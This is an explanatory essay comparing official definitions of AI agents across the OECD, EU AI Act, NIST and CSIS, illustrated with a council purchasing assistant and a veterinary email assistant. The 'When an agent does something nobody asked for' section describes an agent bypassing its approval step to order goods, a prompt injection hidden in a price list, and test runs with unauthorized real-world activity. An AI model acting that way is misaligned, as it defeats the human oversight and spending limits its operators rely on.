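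In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Official definitions come instead from working papers, guidance and technical standards.

### What 18 sources had in common

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries. Its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) examines which parts of the OECD's existing definition of an AI system recur in definitions of agents.

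According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press report on the paper, all 18 sources mentioned objectives and outputs, and the outputs were typically actions. Most also mentioned autonomy. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness appeared often but not always, and many sources only implied that an agent makes inferences. Four of the 18 mentioned data or input.

These counts show what writers chose to put into a definition. The other 14 sources probably took input for granted, since an agent can't do anything useful without it. The OECD's definition of an AI system has no separate element for planning, memory or teamwork, so the counts also leave out these features, which companies disagree about.

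*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the paper's main distinction, which is between AI agents and agentic AI. Under this distinction, an AI agent senses its surroundings and acts on them somewhat independently, using tools when a particular goal requires them. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. The council's assistant is therefore an AI agent but not agentic AI.

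This definition of agentic AI combines the number of agents with how long they run and how closely people watch them, but these don't always go together. A manager program with three translation agents can finish in seconds, while a single coding assistant can work unsupervised all night. Neither fits the definition well, and the coding assistant could do more damage.

The paper also separates autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. A thermostat has some autonomy but no agency. The council's assistant and a coding assistant carrying out a typed request have little agency, because people set their goals. So a system can be an "AI agent" in the OECD's terms while lacking most of what the OECD calls agency.

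For a buyer, the most useful part of the paper is its four levels of action autonomy.

| Level | Who decides | How the purchasing assistant would work |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No-action | The system recommends, and only a person can act | The officer copies the draft into her own email and sends it |
| Low-action | The system acts if a person approves | The harness sends the draft after the officer approves it |
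| Medium-action | The system acts unless a person stops it | Drafts go out at 5 p.m. unless the officer cancels them |
| High-action | The system acts with no human involvement | An order goes out whenever stock runs low |

The council bought the low-action version, but the same assistant searches supplier catalogs without asking anyone, which is high-action autonomy. The levels therefore describe individual actions better than whole systems, so a buyer should ask for the level of each action that costs money or is hard to undo.

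### One agent or several?

Data protection authorities have written their own definitions. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French authority CNIL, compares several of them. The last row of the table comes from Osmond and Jego's survey.

| Body | AI agent | Agentic AI |
| :- | :- | :- |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | A single system that can perform certain tasks autonomously | The coordination of several agents |
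| Spain's data protection authority | An AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives | One or more agents |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Software that carries out tasks with varying sophistication and autonomy | A language model or similar model combined with tools |
| CIANum, a French advisory body | A program that uses AI models to make decisions or act | No separate definition |
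| New Zealand's business ministry | Not compared | A system that performs tasks for a user by designing its workflow and using tools |

Darous's examples don't quite support his conclusion that institutions generally define agentic AI as a system of several agents. "One or more agents" includes one, and the UK definition doesn't mention a number. The council's assistant could therefore be agentic AI in Madrid or London but not for the European Data Protection Supervisor.

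Officials who discuss "the risks of agentic AI" may therefore have different systems in mind. This ambiguity affects the council less than it seems to, because European data protection duties are the same whatever the assistant is called. They depend on what it does with personal data, such as the names and phone numbers of suppliers' sales staff.

### Two layers of duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has no category for agents either. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its help site for the Act, the European Commission acknowledges that people use the term for different kinds of artefacts. It considers two existing categories sufficient, general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. An AI system operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that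 can influence its surroundings.

An agent usually falls under both categories. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on another company's model as creating two regulatory objects, which may belong to different companies.

| Organization | Legal role | Main duties |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documenting the model, plus risk management if the model poses "systemic risk" |
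| The software firm | Provider of an AI system | Avoiding harmful manipulation, meeting transparency rules, and meeting safety requirements if the use is high-risk |
| The council | Deployer, meaning an organization that uses the system | A separate set of duties when the use is high-risk |

A model counts as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it or if the Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model. So a developer may face stricter duties because of how agents use its model, even though other firms choose most of the tools.

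If the model's developer sells its own purchasing assistant, it has both sets of provider duties, even if it doesn't sell the model separately. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), building a model into one's own product normally counts as placing the model on the market. The exception is for internal processes that aren't essential to serving third parties and don't affect people's rights, and it applies only if the model has no systemic risk. If the software firm modifies someone else's model, some of the model duties may shift to the firm. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarizes the answers the Commission's AI Office has given on this question.

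The strictest rules depend on what a system is used for. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not buying paper. If the council started using the assistant to rank the CVs of temporary workers, that use would probably be high-risk, even though the model and harness were the same and an officer still approved every choice.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary. The officer's approval therefore does not change the classification. Human oversight is one of the requirements that a high-risk system has to meet. On the OECD's scale, by contrast, adding an approval step lowers a system's level.

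The draft guidelines also treat connected systems as one system when their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person. A vendor could not escape the rules by having one agent score CVs, a second summarize them and a third make the recommendation. EU lawmakers have postponed the start of the requirements for recruitment systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

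**Transparency rules**, which took effect in August 2026, depend on whom the assistant communicates with. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report on the Commission's guidelines, lists chatbots, AI agents and avatars among the systems that must identify themselves as AI. The duty applies when the system has a direct, two-way exchange with a person, unless it is obvious that the system is AI. If the council's assistant negotiates by email with a supplier's sales representative, it should tell her at the start that it is AI. The duty doesn't apply if the assistant only submits orders to the supplier's computer.

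The Commission has said less about agents specifically. In April 2026, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said the Act covered them "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). Under the Act, such systems can serve a variety of purposes, so an assistant that only buys supplies may not be one, even though it runs on a general-purpose model. On its help page, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

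Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing every external action their agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than wait for a definition. This is sound advice, because these facts determine a provider's legal duties whatever the product is called. In their list of agent types, for example, an invoice-processing agent that handles vendors' data comes under data protection law, but it becomes high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

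### Does the law hold the wrong companies responsible?

Osmond and Jego are more worried about definitions. They surveyed eleven frameworks, compared them with documentation from six AI developers, and identified four recurring mistakes:

- describing a model as if it reasoned and made decisions like a person
- requiring several agents before a system counts as agentic
- treating autonomy as a matter of degree, when the important change is from one model call to a loop with tools
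- calling it "learning" when a program copies stored text into the input of a model whose weights never change

They argue that these mistakes lead regulators to focus on the model's supposed judgment instead of the engineering decisions that make harm possible, such as which tools a developer connects and how well the sandbox works. In their main example, a company runs a model whose weights anyone can download in a loop and gives it access to a live customer database. They say the Act's division between provider and deployer "collapses" here, because the deployer has changed what the system can do and the law doesn't make clear who is responsible.

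The Act's definition of a provider weakens this example. Osmond and Jego describe the provider as the creator of the foundation model, but the Act, as quoted by Tech Jack Solutions, also includes anyone who develops an AI system and "puts the AI system into service under its own name or trademark". The company in the example would therefore probably be both the provider and the deployer of a new AI system, and would already have the provider duties that Osmond and Jego think it should have.

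The case is harder when the council changes a finished product. Suppose an officer switches on a setting that lets orders under €200 go out without approval. If the vendor designed and documented this option, the council is probably just using the product. If the council's own staff write code to bypass the approval step, they may have made something new. Nannini and colleagues raise a related problem with systems whose behavior drifts while they run. It is unclear when an expected adaptation becomes a "substantial modification" in law. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

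Osmond and Jego also treat duties under the AI Act too much like liability for losses. The Act is mainly a product-safety law, so even a perfect definition of "agent" in it would not settle who pays if the assistant orders 400 unwanted chairs. That will depend on the contract and on other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive when its conditions are met.

Their other arguments vary in strength:

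- **Several agents.** They are right that a single model with permission to change a database can be more dangerous than several models that only exchange messages. But they go on to claim that regulators have created a "de facto safe harbour" for single agents. A safe harbor needs a rule that exempts someone, and they had already found that no binding definition exists.
- **Degrees of autonomy.** The assistant runs the same loop at all four of the OECD's levels, yet the council cares very much whether orders need approval. Osmond and Jego's own definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.
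- **Human vocabulary.** They criticize the government of New South Wales for writing that agents perceive and plan, but their own definition has systems "perceiving context" and "planning". These words are hard to avoid and do little harm when the rule itself concerns permissions or logs.
- **Learning.** They are correct about the weights. But they also claim that such a system "has not changed at all", which is wrong if its stored notes have changed. A new note that a supplier is trustworthy can alter the next payment as surely as new weights can.

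The survey attributes the mistakes mainly to a lack of technical experts among the people who write definitions. The OECD paper is evidence against this. According to PPC Land, its contributors included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on it, yet the paper associates agentic AI with several agents. The survey's eleven "frameworks" also include an academic working paper and a press release from a private bank, neither of which regulates anyone.

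Their best point is that rules should apply to things a developer can control and an inspector can check. An inspector can confirm that the council's harness blocks unapproved orders, for example, but no one can check an instruction to "use good judgment" in the same way.

### What a public buyer should ask

A public buyer often has little information beyond the vendor's description. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the consequences for the US government, mainly in defense.

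Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen compared companies' definitions on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a large language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration, and perception of the environment. All the companies required autonomy but disagreed about what it meant, and they varied on the other six features. IBM and Amazon's cloud business describe a range from agents that follow strict rules to agents that learn. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey appears to count them as rudimentary agents.

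The brief describes three problems that this could cause:

- **Testing.** Evaluators can't design a standard test for "agents" if the word covers both a short script and a fully autonomous system. Vendors can also avoid scrutiny by calling a powerful system a simple assistant.
- **Purchasing.** If a government asks for "agentic capabilities" without saying what the system must do, very different products can meet the requirement. The buyer may get a glorified chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than anyone realized.
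- **Governance.** Officials may not know which legal reviews and safety checks apply, and may test narrow tasks while missing changes in who makes decisions.

The brief documents the disagreement between definitions but only predicts the harms. It names no failed contract, wasted sum or accident, and its example of a military planning tool that quietly reduces debate among staff is hypothetical. Gartner's complaint about relabelled products makes the purchasing problem plausible, but nobody has shown how much public money buyers have wasted because the word "agent" is unclear. The brief also cites a survey in which 35 percent of organizations had begun to use agentic AI, but that figure is hard to interpret because definitions differ.

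In their brief, Atalan and colleagues distinguish three views of where agency lies. On the internalist view, agency lies inside the technical system, so officials should test the model and its safeguards. On the embodied view, it depends on how a machine interacts with its environment, so officials should run field trials, for instance of an undersea vehicle in strong currents. On the relational view, it comes from the arrangement of technology, people and institutions, so officials should also examine who can approve or question a decision and who answers for a mistake. They prefer the relational view for defense but keep the other two for narrower tasks.

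It turns this view into six topics for classifying a system. The answers below are for the council's assistant.

| Topic | The purchasing assistant |
| :- | :- |
| Position in the workflow | After the stock check and before the officer's decision |
| Delegated authority | It may search and draft alone, but sending needs approval |
| Team structure | One assistant working with one officer |
| Accountability | The officer answers for what she approves, and the vendor for keeping unapproved orders from going out |
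| Influence of earlier decisions | A supplier list from last year still limits which offers the officer sees |
| Effect on human routines | Officers stop comparing prices themselves and may get worse at spotting a bad offer |

The brief recommends that US agencies require such a classification for every new program that involves planning, acting or tool use. This is a good threshold because nobody has to decide whether a product is an agent before asking what it may do. Vendors would also have to submit "agent capability sheets" that map their products onto the agreed categories. Agencies would then base their tests on the answers, using adversarial tests and exercises for highly autonomous systems connected to critical systems, and lighter checks for tools that only give advice.

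A vendor can't fill in the whole sheet. It knows whether its harness can block an unapproved order, but not how the council divides responsibility or whether a busy officer will read each draft. The council should answer those parts itself and test the vendor's answers by trying to get an unapproved order through. An official who rejects the relational theory of agency and thinks agency lies entirely inside the model has just as much reason to do this, because the council still needs to know who can spend its money.

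### When an agent does something nobody asked for

In the United States, NIST has approached agents through security. In January 2026, it asked the public for information about securing AI agents, limiting the request to systems that can cause persistent changes outside themselves. The council's assistant meets that condition, even with its approval step, because it can send orders to suppliers. A version that only drafted orders for the officer to send would probably fall outside the request. In February, NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents and released a concept paper on their identity.

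On October 16, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. The agencies defined a type of event, the "control incident," which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. The system is the source of a control incident, whereas it is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions.

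The word "uninstructed" is important. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Suppose the council receives 400 chairs that no officer approved. There are at least three possible explanations:

1. The model found the supplier's public website and placed the order there to avoid waiting for approval. This fits the definition of a control incident.
2. A supplier hid the words "order immediately" in a price list, and the model complied. The agencies count this as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident.
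3. A bug in the harness marked the draft as approved. The model had only asked for permission, so this looks like an ordinary software fault.

The council has 400 chairs in each case, but the remedy differs. The first case needs tighter limits on where the assistant can go and perhaps another model, the second needs better protection against malicious text, and the third needs a software repair. Without a record of the model's input and the harness's actions, the council can't tell which case occurred.

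Control incidents also happen in practice. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products. Its investigators found no resulting harm. The article also notes that a purchasing agent may have permission to compare offers but not to place an order, an example of the gap between ability and authority that Foster described.

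The October practices offer the council little direct help because the agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents on long tasks. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued in December that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The definition partly supports this criticism because it measures an agent's conduct against limits set by the operator. In the July attack, OpenAI was the operator and Hugging Face was the victim. A company in Hugging Face's position has no say in those limits and may not know them. The definition also includes implicit limits, which would cover an obvious break-in, but a victim might still have to rely on the operator to classify the event.

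MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part could be more useful to the council, because the chairs might arrive even if there was no attacker and no advanced model in training.

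ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order told US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official writing other than statutes. An "SI agent" in these documents is therefore an AI agent, although most readers would think it meant a machine far more intelligent than people.

### The purchasing assistant under each definition

The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI agent more broadly, as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This is close to Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition, and the council's assistant easily meets it.

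The standard also grades automation, and Nannini and colleagues call its fifth level "full autonomy". They distinguish this from a system that could change its own goals or intended use without outside control, which they dismiss as science fiction. A vendor who advertises a "fully autonomous" purchasing assistant presumably means that it can finish the job alone, but a worried council member might think it can change its own goals or intended use.

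| Source | The assistant that needs approval | A change that would alter the result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| OECD | An AI agent with low-action autonomy when it sends orders | Sending orders unless someone objects |
| EU AI Act | An AI system built on a general-purpose model, and not high-risk | Ranking job applicants, even with approval |
| Osmond and Jego | Unclear, because their definition requires minimal human intervention | Removing the approval step |
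| NIST's January request | Covered, because it can send orders | Leaving all sending to the officer |
| October practices | No classification, but an unapproved order could be a control incident | An attacker's instruction as the cause |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | An AI agent | None of the changes above |

The approval step affects three of the six results, each in a different way. For the OECD it determines the level of autonomy, and for Osmond and Jego it may determine whether the system is agentic. Under the October practices, it is one of the limits that an agent can violate. It does not affect high-risk status in the EU.

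A contract that calls for "an AI agent with human oversight" would therefore give the vendor very little guidance. The council could instead require the harness to block every order until a named officer has approved its supplier, quantity and price, and to cancel the approval if the order changes later. It should also require a log of each draft, approval and sent order, and notice before the vendor changes the model. The council can test those terms before paying, and the vendor can't satisfy them by relabeling the product.

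## Would fixed definitions help, or would they go out of date?

A council can test whether its purchasing assistant blocks unapproved orders because the blocking happens in one part of the system, the harness. The general argument for naming parts goes like this:

1. Test results and duties belong to particular parts of a system, or to particular combinations of parts.
2. People change those parts separately, and they often work for different companies.
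3. So when a report names only "the agent", nobody else can reproduce its results or tell who should fix a fault.

Published scores support the claim about results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1 percent in one harness and 57.8 percent in another, although the lower-scoring harness used about 65 times as much input text. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared six variants of a model in four harnesses. On average, the best and worst harnesses were 7.13 percentage points apart, while the best and worst variants were 0.91 points apart. The variants differed only in their training, so unrelated models would probably differ by more.

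*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no harness consistently outperformed the others, and that a harness that helped one model could hurt another. A score therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness that was tested.

The case for naming the parts depends most on the claim that people change them separately. If one company built the whole system and released it as a unit, a product name and version number would be enough. But Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor runs Composer 2 in its own harness, and customers can add their own instructions. If Composer 2 deletes a file, the cause could be the model, the harness or the customer's instructions.

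Separating the parts can help even within one company. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of its hosted service in which the harness, the session log and the workspace for running code shared one container (an isolated software environment). A bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a crashed container all looked the same to the engineers. Anthropic then separated the three in the software itself, not just in name, so that each could fail or be replaced independently.

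### Will usage settle without a standard?

Perhaps developers don't need anyone to fix their vocabulary. Willison thinks they have already converged on "tools in a loop" as the meaning of "agent", and the term "harness" spread through the industry without a committee defining it. Hugging Face wrote its glossary as a practical aid, "not to enforce one correct vocabulary". One commenter replied that the popular definition of "agent" changes every year. They said a post they had worked on a year earlier emphasized autonomy, and now everyone was talking about models and harnesses.

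Even complete agreement on what "agent" means would not make results reproducible. Two developers can agree that an agent runs tools in a loop and still publish scores without saying which loop they used. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that leaderboards rank entries by model name and may omit the harness, vary it to get the best score for each entry, or treat it as constant. So the objection is a good reason not to spend years negotiating one definition of "agent", but it doesn't remove the need to disclose the parts.

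### What if the model takes over the harness's work?

A more serious objection is that the boundaries between parts keep moving. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, describe a shift from systems in which outside software controls planning, tool use and memory to systems in which the model learns to do these things in training. They write the older design as:

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

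Here π_θ is the policy of a model with weights θ, f_pipeline is the outside program or prompt that constrains it, and a is the resulting action. In the newer design, the agent's policy simply is the model's policy:

π_agent ≡ π_θ

Context management is an example. Harnesses have long summarized the older part of a transcript when the transcript gets too large. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by pruning its own history and keeping what matters most.

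Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how such training can work. The model attempts a long coding task, writes a summary of its progress, and continues from the summary, sometimes repeating this several times. The training procedure then applies the final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. Summaries that leave out something critical tend to precede failures, so the model becomes less likely to write them. Cursor reports that this method led to fewer errors than summaries from a separate prompt and used much less text. Cursor trained the model in the same harness that customers use.

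Agents can also learn during training to decide which of them acts next. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) trains groups of agents to coordinate themselves, without a manager or a prescribed workflow.

Harness code can also become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to its harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets were no longer needed. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) therefore treats deciding what to remove as part of harness design.

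These changes do make some vocabularies out of date. "Planning module" is a poor name for something the model now does as it writes. But a term such as "context management" can last if it names a job and its description specifies which part of the system does it. For Composer 2, the entry would be "the model writes the summaries", and for an older system, "the harness requests a summary with a fixed prompt". The two entries show that the boundary between model and harness has moved. *A name for the things that AI companies are building* sensibly recommends dropping its own term, "neuro-scaffold", if technology changes and the term no longer fits.

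Some jobs can't move into the model's weights. The formula π_agent ≡ π_θ covers only the choice of actions, so something outside the model still has to carry them out, store passwords and keep logs. Sang and colleagues themselves expect outside software to continue handling identity, communication between agents and monitoring.

Anthropic expects the boundaries between the session log, the harness and the workspace to outlast any particular version of those components. It compares these boundaries to the "read" command in operating systems, which works the same way on a 1970s disk and a modern drive. Foster notes that new abstractions in computing tend to join the old ones rather than replace them. The process, a running program with its own protected memory, has been central to operating systems since the 1960s. These precedents are encouraging, but Anthropic's boundaries are too new for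 anyone to know whether they will last as long.

Training a model with a particular harness is another reason to name both, as Gertler and colleagues noted. *CoTrace* (2026) improved the two in turn, testing each new harness with the weights fixed and each newly trained model with the harness fixed. It kept changes that fixed more of the 102 test tasks than they broke. Solved tasks rose from 78 to 88, with four of the extra tasks credited to the harness and six to training, though this split is rough because repeated trials varied by about two tasks. The trained model improved in the harness that had produced its training data but did worse in mismatched ones. The two parts had come to depend on each other, but the researchers could still test them separately.

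### Identical parts, different behavior

Bent points out that two systems with similar architectures can fall on different sides of her threshold for being an agent because of details in how people build and deploy them. If so, a list of a system's parts may not predict what it does.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how much a few harness settings can affect results. Lewis ran the same model in two configurations of one harness on 316 coding tasks chosen because they required a lot of reading. The first configuration kept the full transcript and stopped when it filled the context window. It solved 31 tasks. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model kept repeating a failed command. It solved 72. With a much larger context window, the results were close.

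Lewis built the harness and tuned it partly on earlier runs from the same families of tests, so other tasks might show a smaller gain. But a description that named only the model and harness would have been the same for both configurations.

The description therefore needs to include settings as well as names. *CoTrace* identifies each harness by a fingerprint, a short code computed from its prompt template, tool connections and processing rules, so changing any of these changes the code. A complete description would tell readers which system produced a test result, though it would not predict behavior.

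A list of parts can also leave out the people and institutions around a system, which CSIS's relational view treats as part of the system's agency. Suppose two veterinary clinics use the same email assistant to answer pet owners, and both require a vet to approve any message about medication. At one clinic the vet reads every draft, while at the other she clicks "approve" between operations and barely reads them. A description can record the approval rule and the name of the responsible vet, but it wouldn't show this difference. Someone would have to watch the vets at work or check how long each approval takes.

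### Staying below the threshold

A law that applies only above a certain level of autonomy gives companies a reason to design or label products so they fall just below it. Carmakers have worked with this kind of threshold for years.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its J3016 levels of driving automation in 2014. The levels run from 0 to 5 and depend on how driving is divided between the person and the system. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under specified conditions, but a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 system also drives under specified conditions, but it can bring the car to safety without a person taking over. A Level 5 system isn't limited to specified conditions. The levels apply to features, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for highways and a Level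 4 feature for parking.

SAE revised the standard in 2016, 2018 and 2021 but kept the six levels. The 2021 version clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for people who assist or drive a vehicle remotely. In 2016, the US road safety regulator replaced its own scale with SAE's. The levels probably lasted because they describe a division of work and don't mention any particular sensor or software. They are good evidence that definitions can stay in use longer than the technology they were written for.

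Drivers were still confused. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five Level 2 systems, giving them only the systems' names. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the others. Knowing the level would not have helped either, because Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving on certain highways, while the other four systems required the driver to hold the wheel.

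Experience with a product doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) surveyed regular users of three such systems. Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users and 42 percent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

The surveys show that engineers can agree on a scale without the public learning much from it. But SAE's levels didn't necessarily cause the confusion, since drivers mostly see brand names. Marketers also advertise "Level 2+", which is not a level in the standard.

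The threshold also affected regulation, because California's testing rules for autonomous vehicles covered Level 3 and above. Tesla told the state in 2020 that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2, and so outside those rules, because the driver had to supervise it. This fitted SAE's definitions, which depend more on the driver's role than on how much of a trip the car can manage. A vendor of AI agents could similarly keep its product outside such rules by adding an approval button, even if users press it without reading what they are approving.

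Precise names for parts can't stop this, but they don't require a threshold. If a rule says that any system able to send payments must keep a log, a vendor can't avoid the rule by calling the product an assistant or adding a button. The vendor would have to remove the product's ability to send payments, which would also remove the danger.

### A definition, a scale or a description?

Suppose one clinic's assistant sends routine replies by itself, while another clinic uses a version in which a receptionist sends every message. Three remedies for the confusion over "agent" would treat these versions differently.

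If everyone agreed on Willison's definition, both versions would be agents, because both run tools in a loop. An agreed definition would be useful for indexing research, but a pet owner couldn't use it to tell whether anyone had read the reply. Foster proposes a more durable distinction, that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". This doesn't refer to parts, so it would still apply if all planning moved into the model, but it is little help to someone trying to locate a fault.

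A scale of autonomy would separate the two versions. But Bent gives a similar personal assistant an intermediate autonomy rating partly because it asks the user to confirm "significant decisions", and the rating doesn't specify which decisions. Scales are better for screening. A regulator with 500 products to review can't read 500 detailed descriptions, but could use a rough score to choose which to read first if different raters give similar scores.

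A standard description, similar to CSIS's capability sheets, would record how each version of a product works, but not whether it is an agent. It takes longer to write and read than a label or score, but it goes out of date more slowly, because a new model changes one or two entries, while a new definition of "agent" can reclassify every product on the market. A description is better than a label or score for contracts, safety tests and incident reports, where people need to know what was running.

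### The email assistant on one form

The form below describes the version that sends routine replies by itself. The clinic and its products are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who can change it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Model and version | Larch 4, August 12 version, medium reasoning effort | The model company, except for the effort setting, which the vendor chooses |
| Harness | Postroom 2.6, fingerprint 7c1e. It stops after 20 model calls. The model summarizes long email threads | The software vendor |
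| Tools and permissions | It can read the shared inbox, book appointments and send email from the clinic's address. It can't delete email or open medical records. The password is in a vault that neither the model nor the harness can read | The clinic's IT contractor |
| Memory | The harness loads notes about the pet owner at the start of each run. The model can add notes, and staff can edit them | The clinic |
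| Safeguards | In the model: training to refuse requests for prescription drugs. In the harness: a block on email to anyone outside the client list. On the model company's servers: a filter for malicious instructions | The model company for the training and filter, the vendor for the block |
| Approval points | A vet must approve any draft that contains a drug name from a fixed list. Other replies and all bookings need no approval | The clinic |
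| Persistent role | "Reception", which has had its own account since March 2025 and has run on three models | The clinic |
| Responsible party | The practice manager for what the clinic sends, the vendor for the block and the approval rule working, the model company for giving notice before it changes the model | All three, by contract |

The safeguards entry gives the location of each safeguard, and OpenAI already publishes some of this information. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) labels some protections "model-level mitigations", and the model's launch post describes others that belong to Codex, such as keeping network access off until a developer turns it on.

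A careful reader could use the form to find a problem before it hurts an animal. Suppose an owner asks about her dog's painkillers and the model writes, "Give her half of what you gave last time." The draft contains no drug name, so the harness sends it without a vet's approval. If the entry had been only "human oversight of medical advice", the reader could not have found the gap from it.

The form doesn't include how often the model gives bad advice, which the clinic would have to test. It also doesn't include whether the model company trained Larch 4 in a different harness, which could affect how well the model works in Postroom. Another field could cover the training harness if the company were willing to disclose it.

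The form can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Developers now use automated searches to revise harnesses, but the revisions don't always help on new tasks. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness, one such search method, improved results on one set of coding tasks but made them worse on another. If the vendor released Postroom 2.7 after such a search, the new fingerprint would alert the clinic to the change, but only new tests could show whether the assistant had become worse at answering pet owners.

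A form is harder to complete for a system that creates other agents as it runs. In the systems that *SwarmBench* (2026) studies, an orchestrator creates sub-agents and chooses each one's role, model, tools and context. The vendor could state in advance which models and tools the sub-agents may use and how many can run at once, but only a log could record which sub-agents existed when something went wrong.

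The clinic would still have to take some entries on trust. It can check the block on outside addresses by asking the assistant to email a stranger, but it has no similar way to confirm that the model company's servers are still running the August 12 version of Larch 4.
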